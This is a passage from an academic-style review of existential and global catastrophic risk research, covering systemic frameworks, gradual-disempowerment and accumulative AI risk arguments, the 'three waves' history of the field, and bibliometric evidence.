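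In a 2018 talk, *Sexy vs Unsexy catastrophic risks*, Kuhlemann said that unsexy risks might be far more urgent than some or all of the sexy ones. Her distinction gives reasons to expect that people will neglect unsexy risks, but it does not establish that these risks are more urgent, since a neglected risk can still be small. Her main example, human overpopulation, needs a separate argument that it could cause a global catastrophe. The distinction is more useful as a warning that lists of hazards can easily omit a problem with no clear beginning and no discipline of its own.

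### The world as a complex adaptive system

By the 2020s, two groups of researchers were studying much the same question with little contact between them. Those in existential risk studies thought about the worst outcomes, while the second group studied how risk arises within the world's networks of trade, finance and ecology. The second group had many overlapping concepts. Synchronous failure, for example, is a model of how slow stresses, simultaneous shocks and spreading cascades combine into a global crisis. A polycrisis is a set of global crises that are causally entangled and together do more harm than they would separately.

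In 2025 a team of researchers, mostly from CSER, combined the two literatures into one framework. They treat the world's economic, political, social and cultural relations as a complex adaptive system, in which large patterns emerge from many local interactions. A jet engine is complicated, but engineers can predict its behaviour from its parts, which nobody can do for the world economy. Such systems also adapt through selection among their parts, which need not benefit the whole. For instance, a company that runs down its spare stocks may beat its competitors, but if they all copy it, none will have any to spare in a crisis.

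Their account relies on feedbacks, in which a change in a system affects the system's later behaviour. Stabilising feedbacks dampen the change and destabilising feedbacks amplify it. The team pictures the world as a ball in a valley. The ball rolls back after a small push, but a hard push, or a weaker one if the valley has become shallow, sends it over the ridge. Destabilising feedbacks then carry it down the other side, perhaps into a global collapse, and stabilising feedbacks could keep it there. Stabilising feedbacks can also do harm before a collapse, as when subsidies and disinformation protect the fossil fuel industry from change.

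The framework has four components:

- **Hazards.** Many of the worst come from within the system. Seventy-eight companies and state producers account for more than 70% of cumulative carbon dioxide emissions, nine states have nuclear weapons, and a few companies lead the development of AI. Most of them have reasons of profit or security to continue.
- **Amplification.** This is the process that makes a catastrophe larger than the direct impact of the hazard. In 2021 one container ship blocked the Suez Canal and cost billions of dollars in lost trade. People's responses can also amplify a shock, as when governments restrict trade in food because prices have risen, which usually raises them further.
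- **Vulnerability.** The team thinks it is growing because the world is more connected, less diverse and more dependent on technology. If someone ties together a hundred ladders that are leaning against a wall, each is less likely to fall, but if one does fall they all will.
- **Latent risk.** This is risk that becomes active only in certain circumstances, as with the sudden warming that would follow an interruption in cooling the planet artificially. After a collapse, small groups of survivors might die out because too few people were left to cooperate. The minimum number could be well above what genetics alone would require, which is a difficulty for small refuges like Hanson's.

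The framework also changes the eruption example. Liu and colleagues had classed exposure to supervolcanoes as a fact of life on Earth, but the team points out that much of the world's critical infrastructure is clustered near volcanoes, so even a fairly small eruption could cause worldwide disruption. Governments could reduce that exposure by maintaining backups elsewhere.

The team suggests speaking of global catastrophic risk in the singular, as one overall danger to which many things contribute. *Democratising Risk* had made a similar proposal in 2021.

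### AI without a takeover

Liu and colleagues had already sketched how AI might contribute to a catastrophe without becoming superintelligent. AI surveillance could help the authorities catch someone engineering a pandemic, but it could also strengthen a totalitarian regime, or reveal where nuclear missiles are hidden, tempting one side to strike first.

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, turned such possibilities into a general hypothesis. The usual view, which she calls decisive, is that a superintelligent system causes an abrupt, large-scale disaster. She cites Ord, who describes an existential catastrophe as "a single decisive event". Her accumulative hypothesis is that smaller harms from AI gradually weaken society until some further event causes an irreversible collapse. Most researchers would classify those smaller harms as ethical or social problems and leave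 them to other specialists.

Kasirzadeh's illustration is set in 2040. Fake material has made public debate nearly impossible, hackers use household devices to attack power grids, and surveillance has spread through democracies as well as dictatorships. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. None of these would be an existential catastrophe by itself, but each makes the others harder to deal with. When governments increase surveillance, for example, citizens resist, and governments respond with more surveillance. She presents this as a thought experiment, so it shows how the parts could fit together but is not evidence that they will.

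Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a process that might not involve a collapse. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems cannot work without people. In the United States, wages and other payments for labour make up about 60% of GDP, and consumer spending about 70%. A government that depends on taxes from its citizens' work has a reason to keep them productive and reasonably content. If AI does the work, the government can tax AI companies instead and loses much of that reason.

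They then describe how the change could reinforce itself. Companies that keep humans in charge lose business to those that do not. The winners use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which makes it harder for voters to protect human jobs. In the milder outcome, people remain rich but lose their say over what the economy produces. In the worse one, people can no longer afford basic necessities because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. All this could happen while GDP grows quickly and every AI system does what its designers intended.

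*Gradual Disempowerment* takes the systemic approach further than Liu and colleagues did. Their account still needed a trigger, however small, whereas in this one ordinary competition is enough. The danger is also harder to detect, because there may be no point at which anything visibly goes wrong.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both accounts include only feedbacks that make matters worse. People interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back, and in his view the expectation of very advanced AI could cause major social conflict before the technology arrives. The criticism is partly fair, though Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and coordinate, and argue that AI could weaken their ability to do so. The opposite is also possible. The outcome depends on whether resistance grows faster than the power of those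 who profit from automation, which neither side has measured.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) includes gradual loss of control in a catalogue of AI dangers. Its flowchart leads from capable AI to lost jobs, and then to people unable to meet their basic needs. This sequence resembles the short causal chain of the older hazard-based approach.

### Objections and replies

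Someone with a limited budget can use Ord's table to compare hazards, though its figures are rough. The systemic schemes do not rank hazards. Avin and colleagues acknowledge that helping with several risks is not enough to give an intervention priority, because its cost, its effectiveness and the probability of each risk also matter.

On Ord's estimates, a programme to produce food without sunlight that halved the existential risk from nuclear war, super-eruptions and asteroids would reduce total existential risk by about 0.055 percentage points. Halving the risk from unaligned AI alone would reduce it by 5 points, about ninety times as much. The food programme might still be the better investment if it were far cheaper or more likely to work, but the grid can't be used to determine that.

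The 2025 team argues that such comparisons are misleadingly precise, because nobody can know the full state of the global system and experts cannot agree on the possible outcomes, let alone their probabilities. The team recommends better ways of pooling expert judgement, institutions that can adapt to surprises, and a search for leverage points, where a modest intervention would have a large effect. One candidate is controlling access to the computing power that advanced AI requires. This is sensible advice, but choosing among leverage points still requires rough estimates of how much each would reduce the risk.

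Another weakness is that much of the evidence comes from smaller disasters. The Suez blockage was expensive, but world trade recovered. The team concedes that research on systemic risk has mostly dealt with events well below the scale of a global catastrophe, and that little of it covers hazards other than climate change. They reply that researchers could extend the same methods to larger events, which may be possible. The team's view that greater connection between countries makes the very worst outcomes more likely is plausible, but no historical case can confirm it. Connections also help countries survive local shortages, so their overall effect on the worst outcomes is uncertain.

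Resilience may also not help against some hazards, as Bostrom and Cirkovic had pointed out about Hanson's refuges. Liu and colleagues accept this for a few extreme hazards, such as a disastrous physics experiment, which they say people can address only by dealing with the hazard itself. They present their scheme as a complement to work on such hazards.

How much this concession matters depends on AI, which accounts for more than half of Ord's total. If no defence could stop a hostile superintelligence, resilience cannot reduce most of the risk Ord estimates. Cooke replies by asking how everybody came to be exposed. People have to build such a system first, under pressure from investors, rivals and governments, and a systemic approach can study that pressure. This seems right, although it shifts the remedy from surviving the hazard to preventing it, which most researchers who worry about superintelligence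 also want.

Any institution that people create to govern a complex system becomes part of that system and may make matters worse, which Liu and colleagues compare to an illness caused by a doctor. The 2025 team adds that talk of "the system" can hide the responsibility of particular companies and states. The team also doubts that its framework fully captures slow or interacting dangers, because it still describes risk as a hazard that occurs with some probability.

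## The story of three waves, the seven questions of 2022 and the publication record

Much of what we know about the field's move from hazards to systems comes from people who took part in it. Beard and Torres circulated their history in 2020 and published it in 2024, in an anthology that Beard co-edited. They divide the research into three waves and place themselves in the most recent one, which studies systems.

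They treat each wave as what the historian of science Thomas Kuhn called a paradigm, a shared set of concepts and practices. They distinguish the waves by how researchers define their terms, which values motivate them, how they classify risks and what methods they use.

| | Transhumanist wave, from 2002 | Longtermist wave, from about 2009 | Systemic wave, from the mid-2010s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of existential risk | Extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of potential | Loss of a large fraction of expected value | Looser; many prefer "human extinction", "collapse" or "global catastrophic risk" |
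| Values | Total utilitarianism and transhumanism | Doing the most good over the long term | Several ethical views, with more attention to present dangers |
| Classification | By outcome, and in practice by cause | By how neglected, tractable and important the problem is | By critical systems, vulnerabilities and exposure |
| Methods | Causal chains, and reasoning from humanity's place in history | Subjective probabilities, expert surveys and simple models | Collaboration across many disciplines |

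The longtermist definition comes from a 2015 paper by Cotton-Barratt and Ord, and weights the value of each possible future by its probability. Suppose a totalitarian government rules the world for a century and then falls, but leaves humanity with half its earlier chance of a very good future. Half the expected value is lost, so this counts as an existential catastrophe under the 2015 definition, but not under Bostrom's, because humanity could still recover.

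One argument from humanity's place in history is the doomsday argument, which the philosopher John Leslie defended in *The End of the World* (1996). Leslie asks each reader to reason as if they had been picked at random from all the people who will ever live. Perhaps 100 billion people have lived so far. If the final total is 200 billion, a random person has a one in two chance of being among the first 100 billion. If it is 100 trillion, the chance is one in 1,000. Being among the first 100 billion therefore favours the smaller total by 500 to one, before we consider any other evidence. The argument involves no hazard, and Beard and Torres report that people outside the field are generally sceptical of it.

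They also offer a partial explanation of why early researchers paid so little attention to vulnerability. The scientists who warned about nuclear weapons and other dangerous inventions often opposed civil defence, famine relief and similar measures, because they worried that such measures would not work and would weaken the case for removing the danger itself. The focus on hazards was therefore partly a deliberate choice, and Bostrom's generation largely inherited it.

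### How separate the waves were

Beard and Torres say that the later waves did not replace the earlier ones, unlike the successive paradigms Kuhn is best known for describing. The waves were not schools or social groups either. Many researchers moved between them and would not necessarily say that they had changed their minds. When Beard and Torres wrote, effective altruists with longtermist convictions made up a large share of the field, "maybe a significant majority". The systemic wave may therefore have been a minority even as they described it as the newest stage.

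Some of the work they discuss is hard to assign to a single wave. They include Bostrom's paper on the vulnerable world in the systemic wave, although they note that he still puts the hazard at the centre. They also include Torres's work on "agential risk", which asks who would destroy the world if they had the means, such as apocalyptic terrorists, but classifying dangers by who would cause them is hardly more systemic than classifying them by weapon. In the longtermist wave, the philosopher Nick Beckstead discussed "broad" strategies, such as improving education and political systems, which do not target any particular hazard.

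Beard (2023) told the story somewhat differently a year before the anthology appeared, in the *Afterword* to *The Era of Global Risk*, an introduction to the field from CSER. There, Beard counted Bayesian reasoning, which treats probabilities as degrees of belief to be revised as evidence comes in, among the shared assumptions of the first wave. In the history with Torres, it is a mark of the longtermist wave. The afterword describes that middle period mainly as one of growth, with more money, new research centres and weaker shared assumptions. CSER was set up in Cambridge during this period, in 2012. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom had founded in 2005, closed in 2024.

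Sundaram and Mani (2025) changed the scheme more in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, a review they wrote for the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction and the International Science Council. They credit the three waves to Beard and Torres but put Bostrom's work in the second wave, together with effective altruism. That seems to leave the first wave to the scientists who warned about nuclear weapons, whom Beard and Torres treat as a prehistory. The slip is easy to make because Beard and Torres discuss the prehistory in the first section of their paper and Bostrom in the second.

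Sundaram and Mani, two of Beard's colleagues at CSER, number the waves differently, so the boundaries between the early ones can't be very sharp. In all three accounts, researchers later turned towards systems, but the accounts are not independent, since Sundaram and Mani were retelling a history that Beard had helped to write.

*The Era of Global Risk* keeps much of the older arrangement. Beard writes that researchers were moving from the causes of separate risks to the connected drivers of a single overall risk, yet the second half of the book has one chapter each on natural hazards, environmental change, biotechnology, AI safety and military AI. A reader of the 2008 volume would find most of these headings familiar. The arguments have changed more. The chapter on volcanoes and asteroids, for example, argues that their danger depends largely on human-made vulnerabilities and exposures.

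### Seven questions without a verdict

Sundaram, Maas and Beard (2022), in *Seven Questions for Existential Risk Studies*, thought the field had reached a crossroads. Many risks were becoming more urgent, and researchers had a growing opportunity to influence what the world did about them. They asked:

1. How can researchers choose which risks to prioritise?
2. Why should extreme technological risks take priority over other global problems, and what harm might the field do?
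3. What are the different ways of studying and managing these risks?
4. How can the field pursue a coherent scientific approach?
5. How should it try to reduce the risks in practice?
6. How diverse is the field, and how would greater diversity help?
7. How can researchers best reflect on these questions, and communicate about them, as the field grows?

They explored why people might answer the questions differently and gave no definitive answers. The disagreement between hazard-based and systemic researchers appears in several of the questions, especially those about priorities, approaches and scientific coherence.

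Effective altruists usually set priorities by importance, neglectedness and tractability, and this test does not always favour the largest risk. According to Beard and Torres, many longtermists chose AI safety because they thought their money and effort would achieve the most there, not necessarily because they considered AI the most likely cause of a catastrophe.

Some researchers in the systemic wave would judge importance differently, by a problem's significance, urgency and ineluctability. Significance depends on how many places and generations a problem affects, and urgency on how soon it arrives. A problem is ineluctable if civilisation will almost certainly have to solve it to survive. By these criteria, climate change ranks well above self-replicating nanobots, which Bostrom ranked first among the sudden routes to extinction in 2002. Beard and Torres consider this account more descriptive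 than the one effective altruists use. But it still involves ethical judgement, since anyone who counts later generations towards a problem's significance has to decide how much those generations matter.

Such comparisons easily go wrong when the figures measure different things, as two estimates of volcanic risk do. Ord's one in 10,000 is the chance that an eruption permanently destroys humanity's potential. A 2022 article by Mani and Michael Cassidy puts the chance of a civilisation-threatening eruption this century at up to one in six, but that is the chance that a very large eruption happens at all. Sundaram and Mani set the higher figure against Ord's and argue that underestimates like his could lead funders to neglect volcanoes. Both figures could be correct, and which should guide spending depends on whether the aim is to prevent extinction or global catastrophes more generally.

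Researchers also disagree about where to begin. Bruce Tonn and Dorian Stiefel, whose 2013 scheme Sundaram and Mani describe, followed a scenario to extinction. In their example, something destroys the world's oil. Food and health systems collapse, and starvation and disease kill much of the population. The survivors lose their technology and retreat into isolated enclaves, until a natural disaster kills the last of them. This long causal chain includes people's attempts to adapt. In 2021, Mani and colleagues instead began with critical systems, looking for "pinch points" where shipping lanes, undersea cables and other infrastructure lie close to volcanoes.

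Approaches to managing the risks are similarly divided. Most international rules deal with a single hazard or class of hazards. The Biological Weapons Convention, for instance, bans the development and use of biological weapons, however many people an attack would kill. Luke Kemp and Catherine Rhodes mapped these arrangements in 2020 and found that many lacked clear means of enforcement. According to Sundaram and Mani, the drivers and vulnerabilities that turn a hazard into a catastrophe are governed even less clearly. A government that wants to act on the systemic approach has few existing institutions to work through.

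Researchers have not settled what counts as a global catastrophe. In 2022 Kemp and colleagues proposed replacing the usual 10% threshold with the death of 25% of humanity, together with severe disruption of critical systems such as food, to separate unprecedented catastrophes from past ones such as the Black Death. Even the 10% threshold leaves almost nothing to study. On the highest estimate, the 1918 influenza pandemic killed 100 million people, or about 5.4% of the world's population. Researchers using either approach therefore have to extrapolate from smaller disasters.

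Some researchers doubt that a single method would be desirable. In May 2023, CSER and the Future of Humanity Institute held a joint workshop, after which participants issued a *Statement on Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies*. They called for varied methods and perspectives and for constructive disagreement, and acknowledged that the field had not yet achieved this. Hobson (2023), in *Existential security*, complains more specifically that the field professes to be interdisciplinary but has engaged relatively little with sociology and social theory. This is a particular problem for the systemic approach, because many of the vulnerabilities it studies lie in institutions, trust and political power, which sociologists have long studied.

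### The publication record

In *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025) provide a way to check the story against published research. In July 2024 they searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of academic work, for every document that mentioned "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk", and found 3,437.

They grouped the documents by the references they share, a method called bibliographic coupling. A shared reference counts for less if many other documents also cite it. For two documents, A and B, with n references in common, the strength of the link is:

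link(A, B) = 1/c<sub>1</sub> + 1/c<sub>2</sub> + … + 1/c<sub>n</sub>

Here c<sub>1</sub> is the number of documents in the collection that cite the first shared reference, and so on. A shared reference that 500 documents cite adds only 1/500 to the link between two papers, while one that only four cite adds 1/4. Software then groups strongly linked documents into clusters.

The team discarded roughly half of the documents because they had no connection to the main group, along with clusters on unrelated subjects, such as illnesses that pose an "existential risk" to a patient. They based their review on the remaining 1,105 documents, about a third of the original set, and sorted them into ten clusters. One contains the field's foundational texts. Four others cover AI, pandemics, climate change and new biotechnologies. The rest cover governance, transhumanism, food security and resilience,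 risk management, and how people reason about risks.

The record supports the claim that the field grew and diversified. The number of documents rose from about ten in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. Some of these mention the terms only in passing, but Sundaram and Mani also found a steep rise after about 2010 in another catalogue, Scopus. Their search there for "existential risk" returned only 455 documents. Up to 2010, work on foundations and governance dominated. A cluster on food security appeared in 2015 and grew out of research on how to feed people if something blocked the sun.

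The evidence for a shift towards systemic accounts of risk is weaker. None of the ten clusters is named for systemic risk, and three (artificial intelligence, climate change and pandemics) correspond to familiar hazards. About a quarter of each year's publications concern AI. Ecosystem collapse, a slow and complex danger of the kind Kuhlemann called "unsexy", receives surprisingly little attention.

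Systemic research seems to have spread through the existing topics without forming a cluster of its own. The foundations cluster includes the Cambridge classification of critical systems and a paper by David Manheim arguing that highly complex systems tend to be fragile. The risk management cluster includes work on how network failures spread. In the climate cluster, Jehn and colleagues find an emerging consensus that a global catastrophe would probably come from several interacting stresses rather than one overwhelming impact.

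The clusters also do not separate the waves. Bostrom's 2002 paper is in the same cluster as the Cambridge scheme, while *The Precipice* is in the one on food security. Shared references show which literature people read, and people often cite work they disagree with. This method could therefore miss a real change in approach, and it cannot measure how many researchers adopted the new one.

Jehn and colleagues summarize the change in their introduction. They write that early work assessed the risks from large hazards separately, and that later researchers divided risk into hazard, exposure, vulnerability and response, and connected their work to the study of systemic risk. But their clearest example of the early approach is *The Precipice*, which came out two years after the Cambridge and Copenhagen schemes. Their summary therefore better describes two approaches that continued side by side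 than a sequence of stages.

The search could also find only work that uses the field's own terms, so it misses most research on nuclear winter, which has a longer history and a separate community. Much technical work on AI safety appears on internet forums that OpenAlex does not cover. Counting those posts would probably raise AI's share, while counting the nuclear winter research would lower it.

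Jehn and colleagues advise researchers to build more links with the study of systemic risk, and suggest that ecology and system dynamics could help explain cascades. Some of them have a stake in this advice. Sundaram works at CSER and co-wrote the *Seven Questions* and the 2025 review that retold the three waves. She, Kemp and Constantin Arnscheidt also helped write *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*, the 2025 framework that treats the world as a complex adaptive system. Anyone can check the document counts by repeating the search, but the recommendation is more a matter of judgement, and the people making it already believed in the systemic approach.

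### Recent lists of hazards

In September 2023, the UN's disaster office and three partners, including CSER, published a briefing note that combines the two approaches. Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues (2023), in *Hazards with escalation potential*, looked for hazards that could lead to a global or existential catastrophe once they met with corresponding vulnerabilities and exposures. That is a systemic definition, but the result is a list. The team asked experts about 302 hazards and, with the help of a literature review and further consultation, reduced them to ten. *What could go wrong?*, a blog post by Florian Jehn, summarises the selection:

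| Group | Hazards |
|---|---|
| Geological | Volcanic aerosols |
| Biological | Deadly pandemics, antimicrobial resistance, harmful algal blooms |
| Technological | Nuclear weapons and nuclear winter, radiation agents, infrastructure disruption, hazards from internet-connected devices |
| Social | International armed conflict, environmental damage from conflict |

The list omits AI and climate change because the note treats both as drivers that affect many hazards at once. Ord had considered AI the danger most likely to destroy humanity's potential. The note lists war between states as a hazard, whereas Ord had treated it as a risk factor. Stauffer and colleagues also describe features that the worst hazards share, such as the ability to spread by themselves, damage several systems and overwhelm the usual emergency responses. A government could use these features to recognise a danger that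 is not on the list.

Jehn and colleagues point out a practical reason for keeping lists: most government agencies deal with specific hazards, so a ministry can more easily act on a warning about pandemics than on one about the fragility of the global system. The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 also lists threats, from pandemics to supervolcanoes, though Sundaram and Mani remark that its criteria for choosing them are unclear.

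Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh worked on both the Cambridge classification and the 2025 framework, but his own review from the same year goes hazard by hazard, for a different reason. He limited *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) as far as possible to the question "what could kill everyone, and how likely is it to happen?" The review begins with threats unrelated to human activity, such as asteroids, and then turns to climate change, biological agents, nuclear war and AI.

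The review corrects some of the older literature. Recent evidence suggests that the Toba eruption probably did not bring humanity close to extinction, contrary to what scientists once thought. ÓhÉigeartaigh also cites an estimate, based on how long the genus *Homo* has survived, that the chance of natural hazards causing extinction is less than one in 870,000 per year, or about one in 8,700 per century. But he notes Baum's objection that the estimate ignores the ways in which modern civilisation is more fragile than early human societies were.

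Interactions between threats come up repeatedly in the entries. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks a nuclear war would be unlikely to kill everyone directly but would leave the survivors much less able to deal with other threats. He knows of no credible account of how a natural pandemic could be the main cause of extinction, though one might contribute to it. For engineered pathogens, he cites Ord's estimate of one in 30 this century. He then suggests, without a figure to cite, that the most plausible route to extinction may be one or more pathogens in combination with other factors.
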